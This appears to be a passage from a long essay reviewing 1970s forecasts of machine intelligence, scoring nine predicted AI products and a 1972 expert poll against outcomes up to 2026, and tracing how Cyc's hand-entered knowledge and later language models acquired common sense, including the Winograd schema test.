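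He remembered pushing the date back as the money failed to appear. By the end of the 1970s he expected a powerful enough supercomputer in about twenty years, if people put in as much effort as the weapons laboratories did. By the mid-1980s he expected a $10,000 computer to have that power by about 2020 or 2030. He also recalled that colleagues found his estimate of the brain's computing power "horribly pessimistic". A forecast of human equivalence within ten years sounds wildly optimistic now, but his estimate meant that computers were a million times too slow, and these colleagues thought theirs were already fast enough. McCarthy's comments from 1976 confirm that he was one of them.

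Minsky's memory is harder to check. In the interview published in 1997, he said that he had believed in "realism", and summed it up with McCarthy's remark that hard work would produce an intelligent system in four to four hundred years. The earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing this view dates from 1981, so he may have held it in 1970 or come to it later. McCarthy had probably been more hopeful at first. Moravec wrote in 1988 that McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine within a decade, and in 2006 McCarthy admitted that AI had been harder than he and his colleagues thought.

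Danny Hillis, who later designed parallel computers, remembered that when he arrived at MIT as a freshman in 1974, AI was in "explosive growth" and general intelligence seemed not far off. When he joined the laboratory as a graduate student a few years later, the problems looked harder, and methods that had worked in simple demonstrations did not seem to work on larger problems.

Hector Levesque, the AI researcher who helped turn Winograd's sentences into a test, gave a more sweeping account in 2013. In a passage that DiMarco reprints, he wrote that the general view in 1973 resembled the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, so people expected computers that could converse naturally by about 2001. Gotlieb and Borodin did not share this view and published their doubts that year. Levesque's account also does not fit well with Michie's poll, in which probably only a minority expected adult human level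 by 2002, though some respondents may have thought that conversation would come sooner.

None of these men recalled expecting machines to gain knowledge gradually over thirty years, but there are too few recollections to prove much. When Muehlhauser finished his review in 2016, he still listed asking the surviving pioneers what they had expected, and when, as possible further work.

### Did anyone assume a steady pace?

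The forecasts written in the 1970s can be sorted by what was supposed to drive progress:

| Assumed pace | Forecasts |
|---|---|
| Steady accumulation | None explicitly |
| Growing computer power | Moravec, from exponentially falling prices; Good, from the history of computers and programs, with an explosion to follow |
| A breakthrough that nobody can date | McCarthy |
| No stated model | Gotlieb and Borodin; Hofstadter; the *Life* quotation |

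Of these six forecasters, counting Gotlieb and Borodin as one, none clearly supports the straight-line reading and three contradict it. Moravec had prices falling by a constant percentage, Good expected machines to speed up their own improvement, and McCarthy thought everything depended on discoveries. The *Life* quotation attributed to Minsky, if genuine, would also contradict the straight-line reading, because it describes a machine going from average intelligence to genius in months. Gotlieb and Borodin did not say how fast progress would be, and neither did Hofstadter.

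Moravec's price chart comes closest to showing a steady pace. He called the fall in prices "remarkably stable", but the growth was exponential, with the same money buying ten times more computing every five years. Researchers who gave dates also usually extrapolated from the growth of computer power. Muehlhauser describes a collection with only three individual forecasts of human-level machines made between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz, and all three used this method.

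The evidence that people expected slow progress is better. Gotlieb and Borodin saw little prospect of machines matching human performance on many tasks, McCarthy's range extended to five centuries, and the largest group in Michie's poll expected to wait more than fifty years. But people who expected a long wait did not necessarily expect steady progress. The historian Daniel Crevier wrote that at the end of the 1970s the intelligent machine seemed no closer than it had ten years before. Anyone who extrapolated in a straight line from those ten years would have concluded that it would never arrive.

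Researchers who published forecasts may also have thought differently from those who did not. Someone who expected modest gains every year had little reason to write an article about it, though such people may have answered Michie's poll. The habit of extending straight lines into the future was already familiar, since Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had warned about it in 1963.

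## What had come true after thirty years, and after fifty?

In 1973, experts predicted that prototypes of nine imaginary products would all exist by the mid-1980s. By 2003, each product existed in some restricted form, but none did everything in its description. By 2026, six of them did. The 1972 poll on human-level machines seems easier to score for 1992 and 2002, because no such machine existed then, but in 2026 people began to argue about whether one had arrived.

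### Rules for scoring

Whether most of these forecasts succeeded depends on what counts as success, so the definitions come first. A prototype is a working system that someone has demonstrated or tested, whether or not it was for sale. A narrow version does part of the job, or does it in a restricted setting, but goes beyond what existed in 1974. A full version does the whole job described in the *IEEE Spectrum* (1974) article by Firschein and colleagues. For the talking typewriter, that means typing normal speech at normal speed with no more errors than a human typist makes.

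The vague dates also need specific years. In the scores below, "late 1970s" means 1978, "early 1980s" means 1982 and "mid-1980s" means 1985. The delay is the time from that year to the first version that qualifies.

No panel has ruled on whether the forecasts came true. Some can be checked against published test results, such as error rates in speech recognition. The others depend on judgement, and another scorer might move a date by several years. Adult human level is even harder to score because the poll didn't include a test for it. The best available standard is what people who knew the field thought at the time. If hardly any of them claimed that such a machine existed in a given year, forecasts for that year failed.

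Anyone scoring a forecast also has to check its original wording. In a 1988 trade-magazine column, *AI: great expectations*, the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote that a Stanford professor had predicted in 1962 that programming would be obsolete by 1963, because people would converse in English with neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units. In 2025, Brooks quoted the paper he thought he had been referring to. In it, Bernard Widrow had written that people would teach his planned machine "with the language of men". Brooks admitted that he had exaggerated the claim his column criticized as overstated.

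### The nine products

| Product | Forecast | About 2003 | By 2026 | First narrow version | First full version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic identification | 1978 | Good with fingerprints, poor with faces | Good with both | 1984 (6 years late) | 2018 (40 years late) |
| Universal game player | 1980 | Champion programs for single games | One method that masters several games | 1993 (13 years late) | Not yet |
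| Spoken order taker | 1980 | Scripted telephone lines | Orders from huge catalogues | 1996 (16 years late) | 2016 (36 years late) |
| Automatic diagnostician | 1980 | Aids for doctors | Systems that question patients, mostly in trials | 1979 (1 year early) | 2024 (44 years late) |
| Industrial robot | 1980 | Camera-guided robots for set tasks | More of them, but no all-round assembler | 1979 (1 year early) | Not yet |
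| Robot tutor | 1982 | Typed lessons in a few subjects | Tutors that converse | 1984 (2 years late) | 2025 (43 years late) |
| Automated intelligence system | 1982 | Fraud detection | Programs that search, compare and report | 1992 (10 years late) | 2025 (43 years late) |
| Talking typewriter | 1985 | Continuous dictation, with frequent errors | About as accurate as a transcriber | 1985 (on time) | 2016 (31 years late) |
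| Artificial organs | 1985 | Mechanical hearts | Hearts and automatic insulin pumps | 1982 (3 years early) | Not yet |

IBM had a voice-operated typewriter, Tangora, in the mid-1980s, just when the experts expected one. It could handle about 20,000 words, up from 50 to 100 in 1974, but the speaker had to pause after each one. In 1997 Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a program for personal computers, let users speak without these pauses. In 2003 users still had to train such programs to their own voices and correct many mistakes. Microsoft researchers reported in 2016 that their system got 5.9% of words wrong in recorded telephone conversations, the same as professional transcribers. A year later, IBM researchers put the human error rate at 5.1%, so Microsoft may have claimed equality slightly too soon.

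Dictation was an even older hope. In 1949, the writer Edmund Berkeley imagined machines as stenographers, translators and psychiatrists, and in 1988 Brooks cited this as an example of inflated expectations. By 2025 Brooks accepted that machines could do the first two jobs but not the third, though he still thought Berkeley had no way of knowing whether or when they would. Berkeley was impressed by how fast the computers of his day could multiply. A ten-cent chip now multiplies about 100,000 times faster than those computers, and Brooks estimates that the machines that take dictation are about a million times faster than that chip.

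The order taker needed less knowledge of language, since a system in 1974 could already handle about 500 items. In 1996 the broker Charles Schwab introduced a telephone line that gave share prices when customers said a company's name. By 2003 many firms had similar lines, though most led callers through a fixed series of questions. By a lenient standard these lines were the full product, but by a stricter one it did not arrive until about 2016, when Amazon let customers order from tens of millions of products by talking to a smart speaker. Noisy places remained difficult. McDonald's ended a trial of automatic order taking at more than 100 drive-through restaurants in 2024.

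Whether the identification forecast came true depends on whether one method is enough, since the experts imagined a system that used voices, fingerprints or faces. By 1984, police in Japan and San Francisco had computers that searched fingerprint files, but examiners still confirmed the matches, and the experts had described an automatic system. Face recognition took much longer. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested face-recognition systems in 2002, the best one ranked the right person first 73% of the time in a collection of about 37,000 people. In the institute's 2018 tests, the best system failed in about 0.2% of searches through about 26 million photographs.

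### Diagnosis, teaching and drawing conclusions

Diagnosis is the clearest case of a forecast that came true on time, though only in a narrow sense. In 1979, researchers compared MYCIN, a knowledge-based system from Stanford, with specialists on ten cases of meningitis. Outside experts, who did not know which advice came from the computer, approved 65% of its recommended treatments and at most 62.5% of any one specialist's. But MYCIN covered only certain infections, and a doctor had to type in the findings.

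The experts had in mind a system that took its data directly from patients. Websites offered something like this in the 2000s, but a 2015 study in the *British Medical Journal* found that 23 of them listed the correct diagnosis first in only 34% of test cases. In January 2024, Google researchers reported that a conversational system had diagnosed actors playing patients more accurately than primary-care doctors did. The doctors had to use typed chat, as the system did, which put them at a disadvantage. The result is enough to count the system as a prototype, but not to show that it could run a clinic.

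Tutoring has a similar history. From 1984 a program at Carnegie Mellon University taught students the programming language Lisp by following their work step by step, and by 2003 many American schools were using related programs for algebra. A 2011 review by the education researcher Kurt VanLehn found that step-by-step tutors raised students' results almost as much as human tutors did. Judged by exam results, the forecast arguably came true decades ago. But the 1974 description also included spoken interaction, which these programs did not offer, and something close to the complex exchange a human teacher provides. Conversational systems came much nearer to this in the 2020s. In a Harvard physics course, students learned more in less time from an AI tutor than in a well-designed class, according to results published in 2025. The experts also wanted the tutor to respond to signals from the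 student's body, which these systems generally ignore, so it is generous to say that the forecast had come true by 2025.

The automated intelligence system was supposed to work without people selecting and encoding its data. Falcon, a program that banks began using in 1992, checked card payments as they came in and flagged likely fraud, but it drew only that one kind of conclusion. In 2025, OpenAI and others offered systems that could search the web on almost any subject, compare what they found and write a report. These systems sometimes got facts wrong, though the 1974 article set no standard of accuracy for the automated intelligence system.

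### The three unfinished products

The universal game player was supposed to learn chess, Go, bridge, Scrabble, Monopoly and other games "as one would teach a human opponent". In 1993, Barney Pell of Cambridge University described a program that could read the rules of an unfamiliar chess-like game and play it, though not very well. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi in 2017. It was given only the rules of each game and learned by playing against itself, but it needed a separately trained network for each game and vastly more practice than a person gets.

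GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI released in September 2026, came closer to learning as a person does. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* reports that it scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small, unfamiliar games that players must work out without instructions. ARC Prize, which runs the test, also reported a score of 62.7% with its standard software around the model. The test doesn't measure whether a model can learn bridge from a conversation and then play it at master level, so the forecast remains open.

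Industrial robots had some of the predicted abilities before the date the experts gave. By 1974 Hitachi had a machine that used television cameras to pick objects off a moving conveyor belt, and General Motors had demonstrated one that mounted wheels on hubs. In 1979 General Motors researchers described a camera-guided robot that could sort parts on a belt, so a narrow version of the forecast came true on time. But the experts had predicted a robot that could inspect and assemble products in "a wide variety" of factories. Brooks wrote in 1988 that assembly robots had proved useful, but less so than people first predicted, because they were inflexible and hard to program and fit into a factory. In 2003 most factory robots still welded, painted or moved things in carefully arranged surroundings. Cameras and learning methods have since widened their range, but people still do much of the assembly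 that involves cables, soft parts or frequent changes of product.

Artificial organs came early and then stalled. Surgeons in Utah implanted the Jarvik-7 heart in a patient in December 1982, and he lived for 112 days attached by hoses to a large air compressor. Later mechanical hearts were much better, and in 2016 US regulators approved an insulin pump that adjusts its dose to readings from a glucose sensor. RAND's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020), which reviews the institute's 1964 Delphi study, counts artificial organs that keep people alive among the predictions that came true. The nine-product survey set a higher standard because it also included implanted livers and lungs and control of the body's overall balance. Nobody has built a permanent mechanical liver or lung.

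### Punctual in a narrow sense

The median narrow version came two years after its forecast date, and the median full version came 43 years after. The 43-year figure counts the three unfinished products, because the median of the nine is a product that has arrived. Five of the nine narrow versions came within three years of the forecast date, including two for products whose full versions were still unfinished in 2026. With only nine items and some debatable dates, these estimates are imprecise, but no reasonable change to the scores would eliminate the gap of about forty years between the two medians.

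The early successes worked in narrow domains. MYCIN, for example, had to handle only a few infections. The full products had to deal with whatever a customer, patient or pupil might say. Five of them depended on language, and all five reached their full form between 2016 and 2025. They may have shared an obstacle, because five separate problems would probably not all have been solved within nine years after decades of delay.

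It was easy to make a similar mistake about a planned Mars vehicle. In his 1973 article, Michie reported that a ten-year programme of AI research was considered a necessary first step, since nobody could program solutions in advance for unknown ground. He thought the vehicle would need all seven abilities on his list. NASA landed a small rover in 1997 and two larger ones in January 2004, long before any machine had those abilities in full. Engineers on Earth planned the rovers' work and sent commands, so the rovers had only a few decisions to make, such as how to avoid a rock.

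People sometimes reached a product's goal by another route. The experts thought a spoken order taker might change shopping habits and even the character of shops. By 2003, online shopping was changing both, but customers typed and clicked instead of speaking. Michie's working party had hoped that hobbyists might one day publish their own writing, and the web made that possible too. *Futurism's Track Record*, an essay on older predictions, describes a similar pattern, in which futurists have been far better at judging what is technically feasible than when it will happen, and have shown little ability to tell which inventions would become popular products.

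The workshop engineers did worse than the Delphi experts because they predicted more. They expected the products to be available within fifteen years, by 1989, but in that year none of the nine existed in full even as a prototype. Their four extra products are too vague to score. An "insightful" weather analysis system, for example, might mean anything from a better forecast to a machine that explains the weather as a meteorologist would.

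### The poll at twenty, thirty and fifty years

The 27% of respondents who expected a machine at adult human level within twenty years were wrong by 1992. Moravec's date of 1986 and the end of Good's range in 2004 also passed without their predictions coming true. Hofstadter's guess about chess failed in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion.

Nobody asked the respondents for a thirty-year forecast, so a score for 2002 has to rely on the estimate of about 38%, which comes from spreading the fifty-year answers evenly between 1992 and 2022.

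Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50%, as if tossing a coin, scores 0.25 every time. Treating the shares in the poll as probabilities gives these results:

| Date | Share who expected the machine by then | Brier score |
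|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 27% | 0.07 |
| 2002 | about 38% | 0.14 |
| 2022 | 59% | 0.35 |

On these figures, the field's forecasts scored better than a coin toss at thirty years and worse at fifty. The calculation is only an illustration, because it treats the share of respondents as a probability, and according to Muehlhauser the respondents do not seem to have given confidence levels. The score of 0.14 is what a single forecaster would get for giving the machine a 38% chance of existing by 2002. If instead 38 out of 100 people were certain that it would exist by then and the other 62 were certain that it would not, the first group would score 1 each and the second group 0, for an average of 0.38, which is worse than a coin toss.

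The three results also concern the same event, so they are not separate tests of skill. Someone who thought human-level machines were impossible would have scored a perfect 0 on all three dates, perhaps for bad reasons. A fair measure of the respondents' judgement would need many unrelated questions.

The 2022 result also depends on how people understood the choices. If "fifty years" meant a deadline, another 32% of respondents were wrong by the end of 2022, because hardly anyone then claimed that a human-level machine existed. ChatGPT, released a month earlier, made elementary mistakes. If "fifty years" meant about fifty, it would still be the closest answer on the form for a machine that arrives in 2030. The 42% who chose more than fifty years could still be right on either reading.

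### Was the poll optimistic?

In a 2015 post for AI Impacts, Katja Grace argued that the 1972 respondents had not been especially optimistic. Almost three-quarters of their predictions were for dates still in the future, so they could not yet be shown wrong. Their median predicted wait for human-level AI was fifty years. In almost all later surveys it was shorter, usually thirty to forty years, even though those researchers had seen decades pass without human-level AI. Grace allowed that people who expected thirty-five years might have rounded up to fifty, but she still did not think the typical respondent was much more optimistic than researchers in her own time.

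Grace also noted that participants in surveys around 2015 still gave human-level AI at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2022, the median date predicted in 1972. Public predictions from the field's earliest years were more optimistic, but public statements usually are. She concluded that researchers had soon adopted views similar to modern ones, and had not simply predicted every year since the field began that human-level AI was twenty years away.

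Her argument is a good answer to the caricature that the whole field expected thinking machines within a decade or two, but it is weaker evidence that the respondents were right. More than a quarter of them were plainly wrong, as her own figure of "almost three quarters" implies. The share of predictions that time has not yet tested is also shrinking. On the deadline reading, it fell from 73% in 2015 to 42% after 2022.

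The 1972 group also looks better when we compare waiting times than when we compare dates. Fifty years from 1972 is 2022, while thirty to forty years from 2015 is 2045 to 2055. The later researchers had seen four more decades of work and expected the machine more than twenty years later than the 1972 group did. If they gave 2022 only a modest chance, most of them would have considered the 1972 median answer too early.

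### The dispute over human level in 2026

GPT-6 Astra made the poll harder to score. At its launch on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed people to "the AGI era". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a machine that can match or beat people at essentially any cognitive task, which is close to human-level machine intelligence. Brockman did not announce that Astra had passed a test for AGI. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that he said it was not unreasonable to believe the era had begun, and suggested that people might one day see Astra as its start. When a journalist asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that AGI had become more of a concept connected with the company's mission.

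Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, was less cautious and wrote that "AGI has arrived". He added that 400,000 more processors would soon come into use. Nvidia sells such processors, which gave him a commercial interest in the claim but does not make it false. Astra had solved 97.6% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics questions. It could also browse the web, write programs and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision.

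Others objected to the word "general". The business professor Ethan Mollick used "jagged AGI" for systems that are superhuman in some areas and unreliable in others. Bauschard settled on "proto-AGI" because he saw no evidence of robust human-level ability across the full range of real life. Specialists in Australia also disagreed with OpenAI, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

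In Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* ("GPT-6 is much more capable, but the industry still has not agreed about AGI", 2026), the columnist Hu Zhe made a longer case against the claim. He described four incompatible definitions of AGI, and a system can meet one without meeting another. OpenAI defines AGI by economic value, the AI researcher François Chollet by how efficiently a system learns, DeepMind by a profile of mental abilities, and Anthropic by how much a system speeds up research.

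He also objected on grounds of reliability. A summary with the column gives a working time of 12 hours if a system has to succeed half the time, but 70 minutes if it has to succeed 80% of the time. The summary attributes these figures to GPT-6, although the 12 hours match a published estimate for an older model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The figures are therefore better evidence about leading systems in general than about Astra.

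Hu also described a small San Francisco shop that an AI system ran alone. The system fell behind on rent and approved time off carelessly, and the shop lost $62,000 in its first four months. The shop had opened well before Astra's release, so an earlier model must have made most of these decisions. Still, many adults without special training would have known to pay the rent, and the word "adult" in Michie's question covers that kind of competence as well as mathematics.

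One of Hu's arguments is weaker. According to Huxiu's summary, Hu argues that disagreement about whether AGI has arrived proves that it has not, because a machine that had crossed the threshold would end the dispute. But people can agree completely about what a machine does and still disagree about what to call it. With four definitions in use, the dispute would probably continue long after a system had met three of them.

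The disagreement continued over newer models. In late November 2026, Noam Brown of OpenAI wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra surpassed top human intelligence "in some domains", a narrower claim than Huang's. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that the model was very intelligent but found "very low wisdom". It could solve extremely hard problems but often failed to work out what the user wanted. This seriously weakens a claim to human-level machine intelligence, because most work for other people begins with understanding the request.

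Michie's respondents had only the phrase "adult human level" to go by, and some of them might have accepted Astra. If so, the wait was 54 years, so those who chose "more than fifty" would be right and those who meant "about fifty" would have missed by only four years. If Astra does not qualify, "more than fifty" is still the safest answer. But any respondents who chose it because they thought such a machine could never exist would be right only if Astra and every later machine fall short.

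## How did machines come to hold broad knowledge?

Products that depended on language did not work fully until machines had broad knowledge of ordinary life. Researchers tried to supply that knowledge in two ways. A team in Texas began writing it down fact by fact in 1984, and the project went on for forty years. Others trained programs to predict the next word of a text, and the programs acquired facts in the process.

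### Rules from experts

To build a knowledge-based system, programmers got a rough version running and tried it on one case after another. Whenever it gave a wrong answer, they asked an expert what was wrong and added a rule. *Artificial Intelligence as Common Sense Knowledge* traces this method to painful experience with experts who kept remembering one more thing. A program could hold only as much knowledge as people had time to enter, a limit researchers called the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck.

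The finished programs were also brittle, meaning they failed badly on cases their builders had not foreseen. *Common Sense Reasoning* (Panton, Matuszek and colleagues, 2006) gives two examples. One program approved a car loan for an 18-year-old who claimed to have held the same job for twenty years. Another, written to diagnose skin diseases, diagnosed measles from answers about the reddish-brown spots on a 1969 Chevrolet. The programs lacked facts that no expert would think to mention, such as that nobody starts work before birth and that cars do not catch diseases, so more rules about loans or rashes would not have helped much.

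Douglas Lenat, who worked at a research consortium in Austin, Texas, thought a large enough store of everyday knowledge would solve both problems, and he started the Cyc project in 1984 to build one. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) argued in *CYC* that such a store would become easier to extend as it grew, because people could find a similar entry, copy it and change the details. The program could also suggest entries by analogy. If it already treated disease as a kind of invasion, and had a rule about using infiltrators to weaken an enemy from within, it could propose a matching rule for medicine and fill in most of it.

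### One paragraph a day

The team worked from short encyclopedia articles but mainly wanted the knowledge they left out. One article described coke, the fuel made from coal, in three sentences. To interpret them, a program also needed the facts that half a lump of coke is still coke, that a fire uses up its fuel, and that factories run a process only if the product is worth more than the inputs.

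Lenat and colleagues estimated the labour from the size of a one-volume encyclopedia. It had about 30,000 articles, most a paragraph long, and they assumed that one person could enter a paragraph a day. At about 200 working days a year, that comes to their figure of 150 person-years, or fifteen people for the ten years they allowed. The *Encyclopædia Britannica* had nine times as many articles, each about five times as long, so entering it at the same pace would take 6,750 person-years.

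They hoped to beat this pace. In autumn 1985 each new article still required dozens of new common-sense entries, but they guessed that the number would fall to about one for every ten articles after the first few thousand. The estimate of 150 person-years did not depend on this predicted speedup.

The totals for 1995 come from *CYC* (Lenat, 1995), and those for 2006 from *An Introduction to the Syntax and Content of Cyc* (Matuszek, Cabral and colleagues, 2006). The last row comes from Liu's critical history, *Cyc*, which the blog post *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) quotes.

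| Account | Person-years so far | Facts and rules | Average per person-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenat, 1995 | 100 | 1 million | 10,000 |
| Matuszek and colleagues, 2006 | 900 | 2.2 million | 2,400 |
| Liu, by 2025 | 2,000 | 30 million | 15,000 |

Over the whole period, labour grew twentyfold and entries thirtyfold, roughly in proportion. With a constant staff, a project like this adds about the same amount each year. Its managers can double the yearly gain by doubling the staff or by making each person twice as fast. Anyone who thought machines could get knowledge only in this way had good reason to extrapolate in a straight line.

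The proportion is rough, though. Between the 1995 and 2006 accounts, each person-year added only about 1,500 entries, and after that about 25,000. Some of this difference may come from changes in what people counted. Lenat called the exact number of rules a red herring, because one good rule can replace a million bad ones. Cyc had about a thousand occupations, for example, and a single rule that people in one occupation rarely practise another saved the team from writing a separate rule for each pair, such as that surgeons are rarely masons. The recent total may also include facts that software imported or worked out, in which case people entered fewer by hand than the average suggests.

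Cyc also fell far behind its timetable. Panton and colleagues recall a plan for three ten-year phases, which from 1984 would have ended in 1994, 2004 and 2014. People would first enter the basic knowledge, the program would then learn to understand language and hold a conversation, and finally it would make discoveries of its own. Each phase was to take 200 to 1,000 person-years. By Liu's count, the project has used more than three times the lowest estimate for all three phases combined and has cost $200 million, or about $7 per entry. Liu concludes that the breakthrough never came, and adds that the secrecy of Lenat's company made the system's abilities hard to judge.

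Cyc did find some practical uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic in which doctors could type a request for patients suited to a clinical study and see the chain of reasoning behind each choice. The engineers first had to add new medical information to Cyc.

### Why not simply let the machine read?

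Lenat had considered having a program learn from books but decided that it could not work yet. He argued that a program needs common sense to understand what it reads, so it cannot get its common sense by reading. For example, "the box is in the pen" and "the pen is in the box" use the same words, but a reader knows that the first pen is for animals and the second is for writing. Lenat wrote in 1995 that "statistics, colocation, and frequency do not resolve such questions", where colocation means how often words appear together.

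He also thought the most important facts were not in the books. Panton and colleagues give the example "Once people die, they stay dead", which textbooks don't state. Cyc's builders therefore planned to enter about a million such facts by hand, after which the program could start learning from text. In 1995 Lenat believed the program was close to that point.

Text turned out to contain more knowledge than these sensible arguments assumed. Almost nobody writes that the dead stay dead, but the fact affects nearly everything people write about death. After a biography reports its subject's funeral, the subject no longer travels, marries or gives speeches, while the widow and the publishers remain active. A program that learns to predict the next word can pick up this pattern from millions of such passages, without anyone stating the rule. It can begin with poor guesses and improve them, so it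 does not need to understand the first page before it reads the second.

### Learning by predicting text

A language model is a program that calculates the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a passage. It uses a neural network, whose connection strengths are called weights. Modern models use a design called the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. It lets the network draw on any earlier token in the passage when it predicts the next one.

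Suppose the training text contains the sentence "A ketone is made of carbon, hydrogen and oxygen", and the model must predict the word after "and". At the start of training the weights are random, so with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens the model gives "oxygen" a probability of about 1 in 50,000. The training program measures the error as −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token, so the error here is about 15.6 bits. It would be 1 bit if the probability were one half, and zero if it were 1. The program then calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. It repeats this for billions of tokens.

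The easiest improvements come first. The model learns that a noun is likely after "carbon, hydrogen and", and then that the noun is probably the name of an element. Nitrogen, sulphur and other elements are still possible. To reduce the error further, the weights have to reflect something about ketones in particular, which means the model has stored a fact of chemistry. Other sentences about ketones adjust many of the same weights, so the model can often use the fact in a sentence it has never seen.

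In 2022, Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues tested where a model stores such facts. They changed a small part of its weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it also answered Rome when prompts were worded differently. This suggests the weights held something more general than a memorised sentence.

A model trained only in this way continues the text it is given, so it may not answer a question. Developers therefore train it further on good answers that people have written or chosen. This takes a lot of human work, but it mostly teaches the model how to respond, since the model has already learned most of the facts.

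The amount of knowledge a model holds depends on how much text it is trained on, how many weights it has and how much computing power its developers can afford. OpenAI's GPT-3, published in 2020, came in eight sizes, all trained on 300 billion tokens. The smallest, with 125 million weights, correctly answered about 4% of a set of trivia questions without looking anything up. The largest, with 175 billion, answered 64%, although nobody had picked out the extra facts for it to learn.

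GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens make about three billion paragraphs of 100 tokens each. At the Cyc team's planned rate of a paragraph a day, entering them would have taken people 15 million years of work. This comparison overstates GPT-3's advantage, because web text is repetitive and the model retained only part of what it was trained on. People also had to write all of that text, but they did so for their own reasons, and the GPT-3 paper has only thirty-one authors.

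Models learn some facts better than others. In 2022 Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues counted how many documents in a model's training text were relevant to each trivia question. One large model answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were around ten thousand. A model therefore tends to be less accurate on obscure subjects, such as a small town's former mayors, than on subjects many people have written about. With Cyc, a person could add an obscure fact as easily as a famous one.

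### A test with trophies and suitcases

Hector Levesque's 2011 test, based on the councilmen sentences, offers a way to compare these routes. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) tells the test's history.

The best-known example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large". If "large" becomes "small", "it" refers to the suitcase instead of the trophy. Levesque called such a pair a Winograd schema, and his rules excluded pairs that a program could solve with a shortcut. A sentence about women who stop taking pills because "they" are pregnant is too easy, since pills cannot be pregnant. So is one about a racing car that passes a school bus because "it" is going fast, since "racing car" and "fast" often appear together. The examiners would use only one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a program that always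 picked the nearer noun would be right half the time, no better than guessing.

Writing the test was also slow. Ernest Davis of New York University wrote most of the schemas in the summer of 2010, working an hour a day, and could rarely produce more than three in a session. The standard collection stopped at 285 sentences.

The organisers of the Winograd Schema Challenge held a contest in July 2016, with a prize of $25,000 according to Commonsense Reasoning, the group that promoted it. An encyclopedia article, *Winograd Schema Challenge*, reports four entrants and a best score of 58% in the first round, which used pronouns from literary texts instead of matched pairs. Kocijan and colleagues say that no system did much better than chance. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first system to beat chance on the full collection of schemas scored 57.1% in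 2018.

A straight line through the results of 2016 and 2018 would have been flat, but scores then jumped. In May 2019 Kocijan's own system scored 72.5% on a standard set of 273 sentences, and in November another group's scored 90.1%. Both used language models trained first on large amounts of ordinary text and then on pronoun problems.

### What did the high scores show?

Douglas Hofstadter had predicted in a February 2011 email to Davis that clever engineers would find tricks for this one narrow type of sentence without solving the problem of understanding. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, said that a smart graduate student could probably crack the test, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he did. Kocijan and colleagues, including three of the test's developers, accept that the critics were right. They think solving the schemas does not show that a program can reason with common sense.

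There is good evidence that the old test made the machines look better than they were. The group whose system scored 90.1% on it had also collected about 44,000 new problems and removed many that a program could solve from word associations. On the remaining problems, the best systems scored at most 79%, compared with 94% for people.

Hofstadter was less right about the tricks, which he had imagined would be useless for anything else. The winning systems got most of their ability from general training on text, and developers later used the same kind of training to build models that could translate, write programs and hold a conversation. The test was a poor measure of common sense, but the jump in 2019 was an early sign of a real change.

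### Styrofoam and granite

In the 2013 piece that DiMarco reprints, published nine years before ChatGPT appeared, Levesque wrote that no computer could yet converse naturally with people and that "none are on the horizon". To illustrate what they lacked, he described a ball that crashes right through a table "because it was made of styrofoam", and asked whether the ball or the table was made of styrofoam. He then asked the same question with granite in place of styrofoam. People who know the materials find both questions easy, but he thought it "far from clear how learning from big data would help".

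On 30 December 2023, DiMarco put the questions to GPT-4, the model then behind the paid version of ChatGPT. It answered that the table was made of styrofoam and the ball of granite. When he asked how it knew, it replied that styrofoam is light and not very durable, so a ball could break through it, whereas granite is hard and heavy. DiMarco did not blame Levesque for not foreseeing this, because nobody had invented the transformer by 2013.

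This is weak evidence, because DiMarco tried each question only once and guessing would get both right one time in four. Levesque's questions had also been on the web for ten years, so GPT-4 may have been trained on them. But DiMarco left out the words "the ball or the table?", so the model had to find the two candidates itself, and it gave the kind of explanation that some critics of the Winograd test had asked for. A model's explanation can be good and still have little to do with how it reached the answer, but this one at least contained the right facts about both materials.

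Levesque suggested a better safeguard against memorised answers. He would replace styrofoam with an invented material, XYZZY, and give the program a few facts about it, such as that it is 98% air. Because the answer could not appear in any existing text, the program would have to combine these facts with stored knowledge about balls and tables.

### Exam scores and false answers

Researchers have since moved on to questions that most people cannot answer. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. On the larger collection they come from, specialists in the right subject scored about 65%, while skilled people from other fields scored 34%, even with web access and half an hour per question. GPT-4 scored 39% in 2023. In February 2026, Google reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.3% on the Diamond set.

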